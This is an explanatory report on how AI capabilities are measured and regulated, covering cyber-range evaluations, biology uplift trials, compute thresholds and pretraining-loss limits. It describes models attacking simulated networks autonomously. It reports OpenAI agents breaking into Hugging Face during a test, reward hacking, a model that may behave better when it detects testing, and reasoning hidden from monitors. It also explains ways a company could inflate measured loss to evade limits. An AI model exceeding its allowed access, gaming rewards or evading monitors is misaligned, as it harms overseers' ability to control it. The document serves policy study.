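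Many suspected software flaws turn out to be false alarms, and trying to exploit one is a good way to check whether it is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The model raised relatively few false alarms, partly because it was good at writing exploits. Two companies that used it, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to repair first. Without its ability to write exploits and combine flaws, the model would have been less useful to both companies.

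Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a cyber version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had said that the two models were equally good were relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

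Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so extra spending may explain much of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched.

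The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, thinks cyberattack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. That would explain why two competing companies reached similar levels within weeks. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because companies do not publish all their training data, which may include security exercises.

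### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

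In November 2026 the institute tested models on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute and SpecterOps, an American security firm, spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weakness planted for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route.

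The institute gave three general-purpose OpenAI models a goal, administrative control of the company's research systems, and no further guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time and cost of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

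Besides trying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses about how the defended systems behaved, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. A good engineer does the same when tracking down an obscure fault, so a company that sells a model to engineers would have little reason to weaken these abilities.

The test was easier in several ways than attacking a real company's network. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody defended the network during the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, lacked the cloud services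 that most organisations use, and ran without one of the standard Windows protections. The test was harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and no human partner. The institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do.

The lack of defenders seriously limits how well the test can predict real attacks, because a security team might notice an intruder long before 15 hours had passed. It matters less for judging whether dangerous skill comes with useful skill. All three models are general-purpose, and the most successful was a pre-release version of a product OpenAI launched within a week of the test.

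OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the broad goal. The institute's result supports the rating on the second ground. OpenAI therefore sells a model that it has given its own top danger rating, although the public version has safeguards that the tested version lacked.

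### Biology: more knowledge, few finished viruses

A model can do all the work of a cyberattack on computers, but making a pathogen requires someone to handle cells and liquids. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI could help a beginner with that lab work.

The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction except safety and AI training. The three core tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, were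 growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent, against 55.3 per cent without it) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

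The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit on the full sequence. Its designers expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and chose the number of participants accordingly. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also dated from summer 2025, several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

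*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, and found a much larger gain. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The need for manual skill in the laboratory could explain the difference between the two studies. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to hold a pipette. But the models also held participants back by often recommending the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task, and better models should make fewer such errors.

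The laboratory result reflects useful ability as well as dangerous ability, because growing cells and assembling DNA are everyday techniques in medical research. A beginner with honest aims would have received the same modest help, so the result isn't evidence that dangerous ability lags behind useful ability. Biology differs from computer security because users must do physical work to apply a model's information, and that work slows medical students as well as terrorists.

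### Smooth growth or sudden jumps?

If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly at some level of general capability, regulators could set a limit just below that level. In 2022 and 2023, researchers debated whether abilities do appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, including several kinds of arithmetic, on which small models performed no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

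Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides partial progress. When they rescored the same outputs with partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

Their argument applies to a test like The Last Ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The model then finishes with probability p³². At 90 per cent reliability per step, it finishes about 3 per cent of the time, at 97 per cent about 38 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 72 per cent. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

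The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra varies by test, much as this argument would predict. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared the same two models on collections of separate challenges. Success rose from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the most difficult category. These gains are large, but much smaller than the one on Zero Energy.

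Gradual improvement in a model's hacking ability can still produce a sudden change in danger, because an attack either breaches a network or fails. The level of ability needed for a breach depends on the target. A weakly defended firm became vulnerable to Mythos Preview in April, while a better-defended one might have been safe until the Astra models. The level needed also rises whenever defenders improve.

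Growth has also been hard to predict. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the security tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend.

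Whether this counts as a jump depends on the baseline. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview was roughly what to expect from a larger model after several more months of work. He thinks the real break was that developers could increase model size again. A bend in the Epoch index may also come from the choice of tests and formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. "Seven months ahead of trend" is easier to interpret because it compares the model with earlier ones in units of time, but it still depends on the benchmarks Epoch AI chose and the straight line it drew through them.

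### Correlated abilities may still be separable

Abilities in AI models might rise together because they share a cause. Among children aged three to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both grow with age, but a child with small feet can still learn words. Epoch AI warns that its correlations partly arise this way, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Newer models have more compute, better data and more staff behind them, and any skill that benefits from these will improve along with the others.

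Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything, including dangerous tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each takes its own work, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but regulators would have very different options. In the contingent world, but not the deep one, a state could forbid the work that produces a dangerous ability without depriving customers of the useful ones.

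Some evidence suggests that abilities don't have to rise together. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. People also have a different mix of abilities from AI models. Most people find visual reasoning puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions but struggle with the puzzles, so a single scale cannot rank both people and models correctly.

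The answer may also differ from one danger to another. Knowledge of how to handle a particular pathogen is a fairly small set of facts, which developers can try to leave out of the training data. Skill at breaking into networks seems to consist largely of reading code, forming hypotheses and recovering from mistakes, all of which programmers want from a model. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead doesn't show whether hacking skill rises with general ability, because Epoch AI compared the model only with earlier results on security tests. If the model was equally far ahead in everything else, its attack skills may have followed from its general ability, but if it was ahead only in security, something more specific produced them, which developers could perhaps have left out.

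To test whether abilities rise together without being taught separately, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual task that models have not been trained on, and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the training included. Dangerous skills would be good candidates, since developers have reasons not to teach them. If developers could show that a model had no training in attacks but still improved at them in step with its programming, that would be strong evidence that the two skills are hard to separate.

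## Can one measured quantity do for AI what enrichment does for uranium?

Regulators who cannot separate dangerous abilities from useful ones could still cap both together if they could measure how advanced a model is. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute for this. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it to do tasks.

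The case for compute is that it requires chips, which inspectors can count and suppliers can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case at length and devotes an appendix to the comparison with uranium.

In a comparison with uranium, chips correspond to centrifuges, because both are durable machines that do the work. Training corresponds to enrichment, and the finished weights to the enriched product. A count of operations corresponds to separative work, the measure of enrichment effort, but nuclear inspectors apply their threshold to the enriched product. For uranium the difference hardly matters, because a fixed formula connects the two in any plant that leaves the same concentration of uranium-235 in its waste. A better centrifuge uses less electricity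 per unit of separative work, but it cannot reduce the number of units needed to make a given product. In AI, better chips make each operation cheaper, and better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability.

### Counting the operations

Researchers estimate a model's training compute (C) from its number of weights (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D). A token is a word or part of a word.

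C ≈ 6 · N · D

For each token, the model multiplies every weight by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more per weight.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

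An inspector could check a company's declared training compute against its hardware. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one training run. Each chip can perform a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of that. At this rate the cluster performs 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and needs about 68 days for the whole run. A company that declared half the true figure would have to explain about 34 days of chip use.

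Training operations are harder to count for models that use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives the correct figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times as much. Precision also complicates the count, because a chip can perform less precise 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, yet they count equally in a simple total.

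### The laws that use the count

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use the number.

| Rule | Line (operations) | What happens above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume that the model carries "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
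| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| US export rule on model weights | 10²⁶ | Companies need a licence to export the weights | Issued in January 2025, rescinded in May 2025 |

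None of the three surviving laws forbids companies from crossing the line. In the EU, crossing it only creates a presumption that a model has the abilities the law is concerned with. A company can argue that its model lacks them, and the European Commission can place a smaller model in the category on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. California's legislators told a state agency to review the law's definition every year from 2027.

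The export rule came closest to treating model weights as nuclear material. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, since a licence for those would have been pointless. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, so the threshold for needing a licence would have risen as open models improved. Two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

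### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. Some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has been proposing a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. He also pointed out that rules relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had not covered one serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

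The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov cautioned in a reply that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, which could have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov had previously estimated that training an early Claude Opus 4 model took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and halved the estimate after the disclosure. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of two, regulators cannot rely on public information to enforce a threshold.

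Better algorithms explain much of the gap between the compute outsiders expected and what Anthropic used. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Nesov's rough figures for 2026 suggest faster progress. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the year's new methods cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶.

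Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects this to continue. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives compute more credit, attributing progress over several years mainly to larger computers and observing that companies with more compute also tend to find the better algorithms. The two views are compatible. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but companies use large amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. A law that counts the operations in one model's training misses most of that compute.

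### Ability that costs few operations

Reinforcement learning counts towards the legal thresholds, and California's definition explicitly includes it. But an operation used for reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily add as much ability as one used for pretraining, and the ratio changes as methods improve. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that after the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Two models trained with the same total number of operations can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

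Distillation can take far less computing still. Suppose somebody trains a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 answers from a stronger model, each 10,000 tokens long. One pass through the answers takes 6 × 32 billion × 10 million, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a fifty-millionth of 10²⁶ and costs a few dollars in chip time. The smaller model's own pretraining counts towards its total, but the stronger model's training does not. Training on so few examples mostly helps a model make better use of what it has already learned, so it cannot turn just any small model into a frontier one. The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million.

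Total training compute doesn't include the computation used to run a model afterward. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight. If Llama 3.1 405B processed 10 million tokens on one hard problem, it would use about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of what its training took. An operator with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model that is well below any regulator's training threshold by using more computation to run it.

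Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute should decide only which models deserve a closer look, while tests of ability and other evidence determine what the developer must do. They defend this use because companies can calculate training compute cheaply, even before they train the model, and outsiders can verify it.

Using the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, because an unnecessary review does little harm. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never flags them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has already produced both kinds of error. Llama 3.1 405B is well above it, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it and did better on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. Lowering the threshold would catch more strong models, but also a growing number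 of weak and obsolete ones.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss has an important advantage over compute because it is a property of the model. An inspector with the pretrained model and some suitable text could measure the loss without knowing how the developer trained the model. A more efficient algorithm would lower the loss just as extra operations would.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

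L = −(1/n) · [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(n)]

Here n is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave token i after seeing the ones before it. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 40 per cent, the loss L is 0.92. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is the exponential of L.

Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, since a computer can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) regards this compression as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of using it. If that is right, a measure of compression should track general ability more directly than any list of exams.

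He supported the proposal by publishing OpenAI's own results. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These numbers look close together because the scale is logarithmic. The typical probability (the geometric average) that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 per cent.

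Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a pretraining loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 within three months at the faster rate, or in about a year and a half at the older one.

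### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. The industry would agree on one limit and the milestone for passing it, and then set the next.

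The proposal followed a September warning in which Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for shared safety bars that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

According to 机器之心, he gives several reasons for choosing loss. It summarises many abilities in one number, and it still leaves strong models room to improve when ordinary benchmarks no longer do. A fall in loss may also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning, during which new risks may arise.

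On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want companies to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a poor measure of AI's lead over people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even small models of the time. By that standard, AI overtook people years before it could write a reliable computer program. A limit on perplexity could still slow development, but perplexity would not show how far ahead of people a model was at research, persuasion or anything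 else that matters.

Nobody knows in advance where dangerous abilities will appear on the scale, either. For uranium, Hafstad at least had a rule of thumb relating enrichment to the mass of a weapon. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Similar loss, very different ability

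Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and publishes Anthropic's figures in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit.

His main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the loss column can only be used to compare models from the same company.

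| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
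| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss cannot measure its effect. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by 12 points.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A model with low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with high loss may be capable too, because the developer may have added a great deal of ability after the loss was measured. Inspectors need an upper bound, which low enrichment provides for reactor fuel.

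The same table also contains evidence for Pachocki's measure. Among the recent Claude models, from Fable 5 to the unreleased one, the index rises steadily as loss falls. These models all date from the second half of 2026 or shortly before, so Anthropic probably trained them in similar ways after pretraining. Loss seems to rank models well only when this later training is similar. A company could use loss to forecast the strength of its next product, as Anthropic does, but a treaty inspector would have to compare models from companies that use different training methods and have reasons to conceal them.

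Kaplan's index figures are not fully comparable either. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. This may make Claude look better relative to OpenAI's models, but it does not affect the comparison among OpenAI's models, on which the argument mainly depends.

### One scale for every company

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2 a loss of 0.237, although their scores on the capability index are close. Part of the difference comes from the text each company uses to measure loss. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, while Anthropic uses its own data and units.

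Another part comes from how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four. If the word is a single token, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If another company splits the word into two tokens and its model predicts the whole word equally well, the total loss is still 1.39, but the average per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

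OpenAI employees replied, probably correctly, that such differences are easy to adjust for. For example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect of how a company splits words. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could also create a shared test text fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would score too well. A text made of computer code would favour companies that chose to train on less code, since their models would appear further from the limit.

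### Making a model look worse

Under a limit based on loss, a company would gain from a high reading. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

Auditors would notice that, but a company could also raise the measured loss with a much smaller change. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one harmless token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Each appearance adds about 46 to the sum, so the average rises by 0.046. At the rate before 2026, OpenAI's loss took two years to fall by that much. The change would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from 0.761 to about 0.807.

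The changes that worry Kaplan would look more like ordinary engineering. He mentions a different schedule for the final part of pretraining, additional training goals, and test text in a format the model has rarely seen. A company could also switch to a method that does not predict the next token. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Customers do not choose a model by its pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by weakening the product or lying about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

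Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, provided nobody sabotages the result on purpose. Larsen and colleagues propose that competent auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train a suspicious model further to draw out any hidden ability. But they admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has legitimate reasons to change its methods.

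A company that artificially raises a model's loss may need only a little more training to recover all of its performance. The same trick works much less well with uranium. To lower a sample's enrichment from 60 per cent to 20, its owner has to dilute it with uranium-238, which makes it less useful for a bomb, and then needs centrifuges to undo the change.

### More reinforcement learning

A cap on pretraining would leave companies free to improve their models in other ways. Kaplan expects them to build smaller pretrained models, apply much more reinforcement learning, and perhaps slip some ordinary text prediction into that stage.

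He thinks this could make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If a developer designs a reward badly, intensive training can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic audited four models that entered post-training together and scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

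Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

Stronger pretraining brings its own risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. He thinks capping only pretraining is the greater risk. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure. His wording, "perplexity and other measurements", would also allow a second limit on the finished model.

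Larsen and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about how long a cap on loss could remain effective. They consider it plausible that further post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could then find ways to build more capable models without breaking the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that a developer that stopped at the limit could keep discovering better training methods, then apply them all at once when the limit rose or the agreement failed. Spies could steal the discoveries in the meantime. These unused discoveries would resemble a stockpile of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which needs little more work to reach weapons grade. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would be valuable and an imperfect standard could improve. They would like it more if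 it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

### Is the sudden fall in loss real?

Much of the case for acting soon rests on the steep part of OpenAI's curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, suspects the curve's shape may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but takes the possibility seriously, because OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small.

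GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently than GPT-4 did, and OpenAI may not have corrected the curve for this. If the newer tokens cover more text on average, each is harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss would look worse than it should. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the later acceleration. This change alone could not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

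Anthropic's figures are a partial check because they come from different models and different text. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, so the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly twice the earlier rate. OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold even without its unreleased model.

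So Anthropic's results neither confirm nor refute a jump of that size. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Its pretraining had stalled and may simply have caught up.

The capability index adds to the doubt about what a fall in loss means. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for OpenAI's acceleration as four to ten times, but reports that measured ability did not speed up as much. A fall of 0.01 in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Regulators who set a limit based on past results could find that the next fall in loss brings much more or much less ability than the last.

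### Compared with a sample of uranium

An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample long after it leaves the plant. Compute and loss are harder to check after training. An inspector can count the weights in a finished model but can't tell from them how many tokens it was trained on, so an inspector who missed the training run would have to reconstruct the compute from the company's records. To measure loss, the inspector would need the model as it was before post-training, because reinforcement learning changes how it predicts ordinary text. The inspector would have to trust that the company had handed over the right version.

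Crossing a compute threshold takes a visible effort if the threshold is high enough. The cluster of 16,384 chips in the earlier example would need about six months to perform 10²⁶ operations. At 10²⁵, a site with 2,000 such chips could finish in about five months, so lowering the threshold to catch more efficient models also makes violations harder to detect. Crossing a loss limit may leave no outward sign, because two data centres could use the same chips and power for the same time and only the one with the better algorithm would cross it.

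Both measures do worst on customer demand. Most power stations use fuel enriched far below the uranium line, but AI companies sell products at every level of both scales, and their customers move to stronger ones as they appear. OpenAI's models began to do important mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, also took control of the Zero Energy network in every run it completed. A minimum loss set just above that figure would have prevented both the mathematics and the attack skills, and one set just below it would have allowed both.

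Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and base limits on several other measurements: a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results, and companies might wait some days before using a new model for research. A capability index would have caught o3, which loss would not have, and would be more expensive for companies to manipulate. But it has these advantages because it measures what customers pay for, so limiting the index would also limit the companies' next product.

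## Is the danger in the model, or in the safeguards and access around it?

A company can sell the public a version of a strong model with the most dangerous abilities blocked, and give vetted customers a version with fewer blocks. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted this arrangement in 2026. If the blocks work, regulators could draw their line between the two versions and would not need a threshold based on compute, loss or benchmark scores.

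### One model under two names

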